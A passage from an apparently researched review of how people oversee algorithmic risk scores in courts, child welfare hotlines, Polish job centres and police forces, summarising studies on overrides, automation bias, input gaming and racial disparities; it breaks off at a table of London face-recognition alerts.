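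Judges can't justify every departure by citing other aims, though. With the same controls, Black offenders in Virginia received sentences about 13% longer than others. Judges may have seen relevant facts that are missing from the data, but they could not openly defend a racial difference as an aim, the way they could defend leniency toward the young.

Some of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from the different purposes of bail and sentencing. In the city Angelova studied, the law allowed judges to consider only what was relevant to the risk of misconduct before trial. A judge who released a risky defendant out of sympathy was therefore acting outside the documented role. At sentencing, judges are also supposed to consider culpability.

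Stevenson and Doleac nonetheless expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings too, which would mean that earlier studies exaggerated judges' errors. Angelova and colleagues have good evidence against this. They found that judges' performance varied by a similar amount within separate groups of defendants by age, race and type of charge, and leniency to the young can't explain why judges ranked defendants of similar age poorly. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also tended to increase racial disparities, so they were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

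They also found that after hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low risk scores, while the stronger judges largely ignored such events. The weaker judges' reaction is even harder to explain as the pursuit of a legitimate aim.

So in that city, most judges' overrides probably made bail decisions worse by the law's own standard. This doesn't follow for Virginia, where a judge whose sentence departs from the score may be applying another part of the law. Kentucky's override rate fits either explanation.

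### What the judge read

Court records contain the judge's decision but seldom show how the judge reached it. Albright's Kentucky data do not show which facts the officer and the judge discussed on the phone, so Albright could not simply count how often judges had considered the risk level and had to infer it from a jump in the data. If one judge weighed the level and another ignored it, but both said "flight risk", their overrides look identical.

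A judge can also cite a score that did not influence the decision. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American courts described citing scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. An ordinary sentencing record also would not show whether the judge had consulted a chatbot.

Sometimes someone other than the judge responds to the score. For example, a prosecutor may see it first and offer a more lenient plea deal, which the judge then approves. The score would affect the sentence, but an analyst would wrongly conclude that the judge had used it.

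These gaps matter most to individual defendants. The jump in Virginia suggests that about six in 100 offenders near the cutoff avoided jail or prison because of a recommendation, but it doesn't show which ones. A defendant like Loomis, who wanted to prove that a score had changed his own sentence, couldn't do so with such a result.

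## Experiments on whether people catch a system's mistakes

Court records rarely show which recommendations were wrong, so they can't show how often judges catch a tool's mistakes. Researchers can measure this in experiments by giving people wrong advice on purpose and recording what they do with it. Most of these experiments use invented cases, because no responsible agency would deliberately mislead its staff about a child in danger. In Allegheny County, however, a software fault accidentally gave staff misleading information about real cases.

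### Allegheny County's faulty scores

When someone calls Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. From August 2016, workers also saw a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records such as those on past child welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioral health. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The software converts these predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report.

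If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker also sees the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can screen out the report with a supervisor's approval. According to Green, the county defended the tool by claiming that it had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own judgment.

The fault made it possible to test that claim. Some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss part of a family's history and show the wrong score. The county disclosed the problem. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. The faulty scores were in effect seeded cases, though nobody had planned them. The known answer in each case was only a corrected score, which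 could also be wrong about the child.

The study covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It leaves out reports that workers had no choice about, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the county must always investigate.

Workers responded to the tool's arrival by changing which reports they screened in, though the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among reports whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

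They also overrode the "mandatory" label more often when it was displayed by mistake. They screened in 66% of all reports that displayed the label, but 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. The true difference between correct and wrong labels is larger than these nine points, because the 66% includes the wrong ones. Still, workers went along with most of the wrong labels. Some of those decisions were probably right, since a caller's account can justify a visit whatever the score.

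Workers did better when the fault made a child look safer. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigators later visited, they opened a case for more than half in the first group and 15% in the second. When the displayed score was too high, workers clearly tended to correct it only in the top band. One explanation is that a worrying record gives a worker a definite reason to act, while a worker who finds nothing worrying may assume that the score reflects something they missed.

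When a report's correct score called for the "mandatory" label, workers screened it in at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Yet workers began screening in more of these reports after the tool arrived, which is hard to explain if the displayed score made no difference. Perhaps the tool prompted them to read the records more closely. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the increase to the tool, but they had no control group to rule out other explanations.

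They suggest that workers could correct the scores because they still had access to the accurate records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The test therefore covers a fairly easy kind of mistake, in which the software misread records that the worker could read correctly. It is much weaker evidence about cases where the model has the right facts and still predicts badly.

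### A randomized trial in Colorado

A later trial did have a control group. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool in a large Colorado county for 17 months from November 2020. They randomized 4,681 children, who appeared on 2,832 reports. Social workers could see scores for only one group, and children stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. During the trial, a team first heard the full allegation read aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then looked up the score, which estimated the child's risk of removal from home within two years. The team discussed the case until everyone agreed. Managers encouraged teams to use the tool but didn't require it. According to their notes, teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions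 for which it was available.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child, compared with 0.17). The *p*-value was 0.068, so if the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components in advance, but not the index itself. All six were lower, which is encouraging, but the evidence is not overwhelming. One of the tool's developers also helps lead the research program that the trial belongs to, so an independent replication would be valuable.

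The teams seem to have achieved this by becoming better at telling which children needed a visit. When they had the tool, the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm later, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams didn't achieve this by following the scores. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and having it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores.

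The tool was apparently informing the teams' decisions, as its documented role described, but an auditor who checked only whether investigations followed the scores would have concluded that the teams were clearly under-using it.

In their notes, teams with the tool were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior" that place an allegation in time. Grimon and Mills think the score reduced the work of piecing together a family's history, so teams could give more attention to the current allegation. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

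The score may also have worked simply as a reminder to consider family history, though one piece of evidence suggests that the number itself mattered. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, teams tried to look up the score but couldn't because of a temporary problem. Those children fared about as well as the control group.

The trial also provides some evidence that when teams saw the highest possible score, 20, and still decided against a visit, they usually seem to have had good reason. Without the tool, children who would have scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. With the tool, the figure was about 0.1. This comparison is based on a small group and has a *p*-value of 0.07. Grimon and Mills conclude that a rule like Allegheny's "mandatory" label would have added little.

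They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favored the algorithm, and for realistic benefits from an investigation, this policy would have done no better than the teams that had the tool. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the tool did. The tool may also have corrected people's errors. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. This finding is tentative because the sample included only about 170 Black children.

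### Which conditions kept judgment real

The Colorado teams' clearest advantage was that they had information the tool lacked. The current allegation was not one of its inputs, partly because the county did not upload the text of new reports to the state servers that calculated the scores. The teams knew this, and their training included examples of misleading scores. In one, a child had no child welfare history but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse. State law requires an investigation in that case, even though the score would probably be low. The teams therefore had a specific reason to look beyond the score, which is more useful than a general warning that software makes mistakes.

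Team discussion may also have helped, because a worker who has to persuade four colleagues can't easily accept a number without giving a reason. Every team in the trial held a discussion, though, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. Grimon and Mills found hints of greater benefits in larger teams, but the differences in child harm were too uncertain to interpret, and the county did not assign team sizes at random.

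Call workers in Allegheny normally made the initial decision alone and still corrected many faulty scores, so group discussion doesn't seem to be essential to catching errors. Workers in both counties had information from outside the score and could depart from it, though in Allegheny they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval.

### When the contradiction is in plain view

Simulated decisions let researchers control what people see. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had three new teachers but only two permanent jobs. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from human resources and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow. Half read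 that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

Few people dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% did so when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, they were 4.8% and 8.6%.

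The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal that involved a discriminatory algorithm. Many of them mentioned the scandal in their answers. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the two sources was smaller and not statistically significant. The civil servants' caution may therefore have been partly a reaction to recent news.

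In the second study, members of the public were more likely to follow a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan surname (12.3%) than a Dutch one (8.6%), regardless of the score's source. Civil servants showed the reverse pattern (5.0% and 8.3%), possibly also because of the scandal. The public's result suggests that reviewers may override a system's mistakes about some groups more readily than its mistakes about others, but the evidence is weak because the difference was significant only in a one-sided test.

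Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as trusting an algorithm more than a human expert when other evidence contradicts both equally, and they found none. But their task made the contradiction unusually easy to notice, because a small table showed the score beside the evaluation that contradicted it. A caseworker may have to search a long file to find evidence against a score, and people who stop searching also show automation bias. The task also had no correct answer, and a few critical remarks may not have justified rejecting a score described as 95% accurate.

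### Predicting from the same facts

In a study of predicting reoffending, participants had no separate evidence to check the algorithm's predictions against. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested a machine learning version of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. The 609 participants were 541 people from an online research platform and 68 students and professionals in fields such as data science, criminology and psychology. Each estimated the risk of violent reoffending in 11 partly artificial cases, using the same 23 facts about the prisoner that RisCanvi uses. Most then saw the algorithm's prediction and could change their answer.

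Seeing the prediction generally improved accuracy, but few of the gains were statistically significant. For the students and professionals, the average AUC, the accuracy measure used earlier for VioGén, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Specialists in criminal justice and related fields changed their answers in 37% of cases, compared with only 13% for data scientists. These figures are evidence that the algorithm influenced people, but they don't measure how often people rejected its mistakes. Someone who moves every estimate halfway toward the algorithm's prediction, as some data scientists said they did, will be more accurate on average if the algorithm is fairly good, but less accurate in the cases it gets wrong.

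Portela and colleagues also held group discussions with some of the professionals, including six who worked for Catalonia's justice department. Some said that when they fill in the real form, they sometimes "compensate" for a high answer on one item with a lower answer on another, so that the final score matches their own view of the prisoner. This input adjustment casts further doubt on the official claim that staff agree with RisCanvi at least 95% of the time. Six people are too few to show how common the practice is, but they had little reason to invent it.

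### Whether judging first helps

A common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's advice, so that they have to read the file and the advice can't shape their first impression. The best recent test of this idea had disappointing results.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The study calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told all the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but set its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before answering. The others answered first, then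 saw the advice and could change their answers.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last set was wrong, so people caught the AI's mistakes 58% of the time. Those who saw the advice first caught 65% of the mistakes, while those who judged first caught only 52%, about the same as tossing a coin. Groups of 24 people are too small to conclude that judging first does harm, but it clearly wasn't a reliable safeguard.

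The participants who judged first were able to classify the recordings themselves. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment and, once the AI had deteriorated, were more accurate than their final ones. But their confidence in those first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when it kept contradicting them. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and when the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed it.

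In the first set, the AI was right nine times out of ten, so participants would have done better to accept all its advice. They rejected too much good advice at the start and accepted too much bad advice later.

Asking people to judge first may have another weakness. In one round of Portela and colleagues' study, people who expected to see the algorithm's prediction made worse initial estimates (AUC 0.58) than people who knew they would get no help (0.65). The first group may have put less effort into estimates they could revise later. However, the second group had only 17 members, and there was no such difference in an earlier round.

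A simulation of welfare decisions, with language models in place of human reviewers, produced a much more favorable result for judging a case before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. In *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, four models decided whether applicants were eligible for benefits, while equations tracked the reviewers' attention and trust. Over 16,070 decisions, the rate at which the models corrected errors in routine cases was 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points lower when they saw the recommendation before making a provisional judgment. The paper describes this as evidence about the likely direction of an effect, not an estimate of human behavior.

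The physicians' results are a good reason to take that warning seriously. The simulation suggests that early advice can distort a reviewer's reading of a case, which may also happen to people. But the physicians who judged first formed an independent view and then abandoned it. A language model may not come to doubt its own ability after repeated contradiction, at least not as a person does. Evidence about physicians should therefore count for more in deciding how people review cases, even though the simulation included far more decisions.

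### Why the results differ

The live studies are more encouraging than the heart-sound experiment, but realism can't fully explain the difference, since most participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's entirely hypothetical task still rejected the score. The evidence people had besides the system's output is a better explanation.

| Study | Reviewers | Evidence besides the system's output | Result |
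|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Allegheny call workers | The caller's account and accurate records | Overrode 43% of wrong "mandatory" labels and 34% of all such labels |
| Grimon and Mills | Colorado social work teams | The current allegation and family records | Fewer injuries, without following the scores |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Dutch public and civil servants | A written evaluation that contradicted the score | 5% to 12% followed the algorithm |
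| Portela and colleagues | Online participants, students and professionals | The same facts the algorithm used | Somewhat more accurate after seeing its prediction |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians and medical students | The heart recording that the AI's advice concerned | Less accurate as the AI deteriorated |

People resisted wrong advice best when they had separate evidence that was easy to interpret. A caller's description of an injury gives a social worker definite evidence against a low score. A faint heart murmur is ambiguous, so a physician who reads advice that contradicts what they heard can easily conclude that they misheard. This supports the earlier objection to Green's general claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

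The stakes also differ. A call worker's mistake can leave a child in danger, whereas Portela and colleagues' online participants risked losing a one-pound bonus. Higher stakes should encourage people to read more carefully, but they can also encourage defensive decisions, because a worker who dismisses a high score will have to justify that decision if the child is later hurt. This may help explain why Allegheny's workers corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high.

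People may try harder in a study than they do at work. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight staff members at Colorado's unemployment insurance agency draft follow-up questions for old claims, sometimes with an AI tool and sometimes without. Quality reviewers, who didn't know where each draft came from, compared the unaided drafts with the agency's original work on the same claims. They preferred the unaided drafts 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The eight may have been better than average at the job, but they also had no backlog and knew that someone would evaluate their work.

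These staff used the AI's drafts unchanged only 22% of the time, and their edits generally improved the drafts. Magesh and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance, but the same staff might edit less on a busy day. This possibility makes the heart-sound results seem worse, because those participants worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

Fatigue probably doesn't explain much of the physicians' poor performance, since they heard only 40 recordings and could take a break halfway through. Workload is a more serious limit on the live findings. A quarter of the Colorado teams' discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, whereas Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. Nobody has shown that staff with so little time would catch errors as the social workers did.

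According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, wrong prompts have misled radiologists in experiments, and wrong advice has misled physicians who had AI training. These experiments don't establish how often such harm occurs in routine practice.

The length of a study matters because over-reliance can take time to develop. The physicians had only one session to notice that an unfamiliar system was failing. Allegheny's workers and the Colorado teams had months to learn how their tools behaved, but both studies cover only the first 17 months of use. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was about the same for children who entered during each of the first three quarters of the trial. It disappeared for those who entered in the last quarter, perhaps because the researchers had little time left to observe their hospital visits.

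Many of the workers in both counties had also learned to screen reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would be as good at correcting its errors, since they would have had less practice interpreting the raw records. A study that ended after 17 months could not test this, and staff turnover in child welfare is high.

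## Observation and interviews in offices, courts and police forces

By interviewing staff and watching them work, researchers can study pressures that participants in experiments rarely face, such as fear of a supervisor or a queue outside the door. They can also learn about things that a system's records don't show, such as a question that a caseworker never asked. Some of the most detailed research of this kind comes from Poland's job centers, where staff almost never overrode a tool that many of them disliked.

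### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, almost 350 Polish job centers used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which they could not appeal. The first was for people likely to find work quickly. The second covered about two-thirds of people and gave them the widest choice of help, such as training or subsidized work. The third, with around 30%, was for people with serious difficulties. They had no right to most programs, and local offices seldom offered the few designed for them.

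The software applied a fixed formula to the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age and education, from the person's registration record. A counselor chose the other 16 from set lists during an interview. The software added up the points for each answer and suggested a profile, which the counselor could accept or change.

The tool was officially advisory, but the labor ministry also wanted decisions to be more uniform across the country, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. These aims conflict because every override makes decisions less uniform. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that counselors changed only 0.58% of profiles in the early period. About half of the counselors had never changed one. The rate seems to have risen later, but *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska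 and Mazur, 2025) reports that it stayed below 4%.

The ministry treated the low rate of corrections as evidence that the tool worked. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) examines the tool's statistical reports, some of which became available after a digital rights group won a court case. The reports proposed relying on counselors' intuition and treating each correction as a sign that the tool had made a mistake, so few corrections meant few mistakes. Yet the reports also acknowledged that counselors avoided making corrections, which means the ministry was citing their deference to the tool as a reason to trust it. The ministry never properly tested whether the tool measured what it was meant to.

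### Why counselors rarely changed a profile

Counselors had little time for each interview. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counselor. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. Nationally, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of those in 2015 took four minutes or less. A counselor who asked all 16 questions in four minutes would have had 15 seconds for each question and its answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counselors skipped some questions.

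Counselors had to type a justification to change a profile, which took extra time, but they could accept one without explanation. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Accepting a wrong profile was much less risky for the counselor, since the unemployed person couldn't appeal and often didn't know their profile.

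These pressures can produce over-reliance without automation bias. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why counselors who were critical of the algorithm still seldom overrode it. They attribute much of the reluctance to policy and to how the work was organized, including the electronic surveillance. Training on automation bias would probably not have helped a counselor who already thought the profile was wrong.

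*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later study of the same tool, groups the influences on oversight into four types: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence offers plausible examples of each. The ministry's conflicting aims are policy influences, while caseloads and managers' instructions are organizational. Professionalism might cover how far counselors feel responsible for the decision. The on-screen warning and the justification box are part of the technology, and are probably the easiest of these influences to change. The ministry eventually added a list of ready-made reasons to encourage staff to correct profiles they thought were wrong.

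Managers influenced how staff used the tool by passing on the ministry's policy. In many areas the software effectively made the decision, while elsewhere counselors treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Almost a third of offices changed no profiles in the first six months. The national override rate combines all these offices, so it describes few of them well.

In a 2019 survey, researchers asked one randomly chosen counselor in each of 190 job centers what they did when a profile seemed wrong. This is close to asking what share of errors they catch, although the counselors themselves decide what counts as an error.

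| When the profile seemed wrong, the counselor | Share of counselors |
|---|---|
| always corrected it | 18% |
| usually corrected it | 40% |
| corrected it about half the time | 9% |
| usually left it alone | 24% |
| never corrected it | 9% |

A third of counselors usually or always let a profile stand when they believed it was wrong. But the other answers are hard to reconcile with the override rate. If "usually" means three times out of four, counselors corrected about 59% of the profiles they disagreed with. If they changed fewer than 4% of all profiles, they disagreed with at most about 7%. That is surprisingly low, given that 80% of job centers wanted the tool changed, according to a government evaluation. Counselors may have exaggerated their willingness to correct profiles, or they may have seldom disagreed with a profile because they had chosen the profiling answers with the result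 in mind.

### The choices made before the score

Interviews with counselors partly support the second explanation. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had more than 20 possible answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although people often mentioned both.

Counselors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with homeless clients. One chose "too much competition" if the main problem was that employers wanted an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another kept asking questions until the client mentioned a problem on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure the client ended up in the third profile whatever the score was.

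A counselor who chooses the nearest available answer may have no particular result in mind, so this isn't necessarily input adjustment. In the third approach, however, the counselor decides on the profile first. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that caseworkers sometimes used data entry to influence the result. None of this appears in the override rate, and the interviews don't show how often it happened.

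Unemployed clients could rarely notice a wrong answer. The ministry suspected them of trying to cheat and advised counselors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers from them. One person the researchers interviewed had not known that the conversation was a profiling interview and never learned the result.

Staff could also depart from the policy after accepting a profile, and the software would have recorded these cases as ordinary agreement with the profile. In exceptional cases, the law let job centers offer people in the first profile help meant for the second. One senior manager told staff to use this exception for motivated clients, because their success would raise the office's performance figures and bonuses, and called this picking raisins. Some offices saw people in the third profile as rarely as twice a year, and one counselor welcomed not having to "take care of them."

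The Polish government scrapped the tool by December 2019. The country's constitutional court had ruled that an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified the data the tool used. The ruling did not depend on whether counselors exercised any real oversight.

### Child welfare workers and the score

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also felt watched, but they overrode their tool far more often. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews and observation to describe how about a dozen of the hotline's workers and supervisors interpreted a risk score that came with no explanation. They compared the score with what the caller had said and with other details that the model didn't have. Some learned how the tool behaved by guessing the score before they saw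 it.

The workers also knew that the tool predicted events over the next two years, such as a child's removal from home, while they were mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now. A worker could therefore believe the score and still decide against an investigation.

Some workers felt pressure to agree with the tool because they believed the county was monitoring how often they disagreed. Yet in the earlier study of faulty scores, staff at the same hotline overrode about a third of "mandatory" labels, so monitoring can't fully explain Poland's override rate. Allegheny's workers had more evidence about each case, and the procedure also differed. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that a call worker gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then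 read the report and the score and made the final decision. In Poland, one counselor handled the whole process in about five minutes.

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* avoids part of this problem by analyzing word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to old records or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it.

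These explanations may be sound, since the tools do rely heavily on past records. But a caseworker who had already decided could also use them as an excuse to dismiss the score. Researchers can't tell which is happening from a transcript unless they also track what later happened to the children. In the Colorado trial, which did track this, teams with access to the scores made better decisions without adhering closely to them.

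### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues combined their interviews and observation in Allegheny with records of the county's decisions to examine whether workers reduced or increased the tool's racial disparities. They first reported that investigating every child with a high score would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and white children, and that workers using the tool had reduced the gap to nine points.

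The county then told the researchers that it used different data and rules for its own analysis, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with that dataset in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The first three rows below use their corrected figures. The last row applies the same method to the smaller group of children whose scores triggered the "mandatory" label.

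| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, all scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The main finding still held, because workers' decisions were less unequal than the tool's alone would have been. But nobody was proposing to let the tool decide alone, and the size of the reduction in inequality depends on the cutoff chosen for that hypothetical policy. The gap was almost the same as before the tool was introduced.

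But a simple comparison over time can't isolate the tool's effect. In a study accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and coauthors used the tool's introduction to estimate that effect and found that the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because workers may have become somewhat more even-handed with the tool's help while remaining more even-handed than the tool itself.

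The new data reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers who used it (51.0% against 46.5%). In the second, it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from their data which is more accurate. They also object to judging workers by the outcomes the tool predicts, and compare doing so to scoring a player in "a game they are not actually playing."

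The fieldwork suggests how workers narrowed the racial gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research team, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. In this worker's view, a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." If Black parents are more likely to have such records, ignoring old ones reduces the disparity even when the worker isn't thinking about race. The summary leaves open whether workers reduced the disparity intentionally.

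### Judges who ignored the tool

Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) compares the use of algorithms in American criminal courts and online newsrooms. Christin spent time in both and found that staff in each did not use the algorithms as managers expected. Court staff rarely refused outright to use risk scores. Some left the score in the file and carried on as before, which Christin calls foot-dragging. Others practiced gaming, adjusting the entries on the forms they filled in to get the score they wanted.

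Foot-dragging and gaming would protect someone who worried that a tool could be used to judge their performance. Pruss (2023) notes in *Ghosting the Machine* that legal professionals in Christin's research felt threatened in this way. Both practices are also much harder for a manager to detect than open criticism.

In 2020 Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to consult a new sentencing tool, which used facts such as age and prior convictions to estimate the chance of reconviction within three years of release. The state hoped the tool would help judges find people suitable for alternatives to prison. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials across the state and found that judges routinely ignored it. They called it "useless" and "a non-thing", and some did not know they were supposed to use it.

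Part of the problem was that the tool now did little. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges the risk scores. For people with low or high scores, the tool now only encouraged the judge to order more information, usually a report on the defendant's background. In many counties that report contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. In other counties it already included a different risk assessment.

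The commission had also communicated badly, partly because the pandemic disrupted its information campaign. One judge had no idea where the recommendations would appear and wondered whether to expect an email or "a winter weather alert." Another was attending an online training session during the interview with Pruss.

Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Many judges worried about racial bias or thought that experienced judges would do better than a formula. But most also wanted more data at sentencing, and even those enthusiastic about risk assessment in general dismissed this tool. Trying to persuade them that algorithms are trustworthy would probably have achieved little.

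Pennsylvania's juvenile probation officers had better reason to use their risk questionnaire than judges had to use the sentencing tool. The questionnaire helped officers plan a young person's supervision, which was already part of their job, while the sentencing tool mostly gave judges a reason to order another document.

Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling fits the sentencing tool well. The state legislature required a risk assessment tool in 2010, and the commission spent nearly a decade developing one. The final version met the requirement but did not affect sentences, a result that the commission's own early data analysis supports. Pruss concludes that courts should abolish such tools because they use up money and give a false impression of reform. That objection is reasonable for this tool but too broad as a general conclusion, because the evidence from other states is mixed and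 Virginia's judges did respond to their scores.

The judges' neglect may even have helped some defendants. A background report could take 60 days, so ordering one might have kept a low-risk person with a short likely sentence in jail for longer. Probation officers had also feared getting more requests than they had the staff to handle. An auditor who recorded only that judges weren't complying would have missed both problems.

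### Predictions for police patrols

Police officers have also resisted tools that could be used to monitor them. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne interviewed and observed 75 people over two and a half years of fieldwork on data use in the Los Angeles Police Department. One of the department's programs, PredPol, marked small areas on a map where it predicted property crime, and officers were supposed to spend spare time there. Many thought they already knew where crime happened. The police union resisted the department's plan to switch on location trackers in patrol cars, which would have shown managers where officers went.

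Another Los Angeles program gave points to individuals. A person received five points for a violent criminal record, for example, and one point for each contact with the police. Officers paid more attention to people with many points, and each stop added to the person's total. Unlike input adjustment, this resulted from officers using the system as designed, so an audit that looked only for false entries would not find it.

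In the Dutch police, the most important departure from the documented role occurred between the software and the officers on patrol. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), a 31-month study by Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, describes how the police used a learning algorithm to predict where and when crimes would occur. Intelligence officers had to pass its predictions to police managers, who decided where to send patrols.

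At first the intelligence officers only passed on the predictions. But nobody could tell the managers why the algorithm had picked a particular place, so the intelligence officers began to supply their own interpretations. Eventually they chose which predictions to pass on and replaced some with their own judgment. The managers could not check the algorithm's output themselves, so they depended on the intelligence officers.

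This is unusually good evidence of a growing gap, because the researchers were present throughout and could see the role change. The change also makes the software harder to evaluate. If burglaries fell after a patrol, the police might credit the algorithm even though an intelligence officer had already discarded its prediction.

The officers' changes may have been improvements. The officers knew about local events and recent arrests, and a manager probably needs a reason before moving a patrol. But the officers' judgment reached managers with the authority of an algorithm, so neither the managers nor the public had much reason to question it.

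### Live face recognition in London

Between June 2018 and February 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of the London police's ten trials of live face recognition, where they counted officers' decisions as well as observing them. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a list of wanted people and sent an alert when it found a possible match. Officers were then supposed to compare the two images and decide whether the match was credible before colleagues stopped the person.

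The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) analyzes 42 alerts.

| Stage | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Alerts analyzed | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
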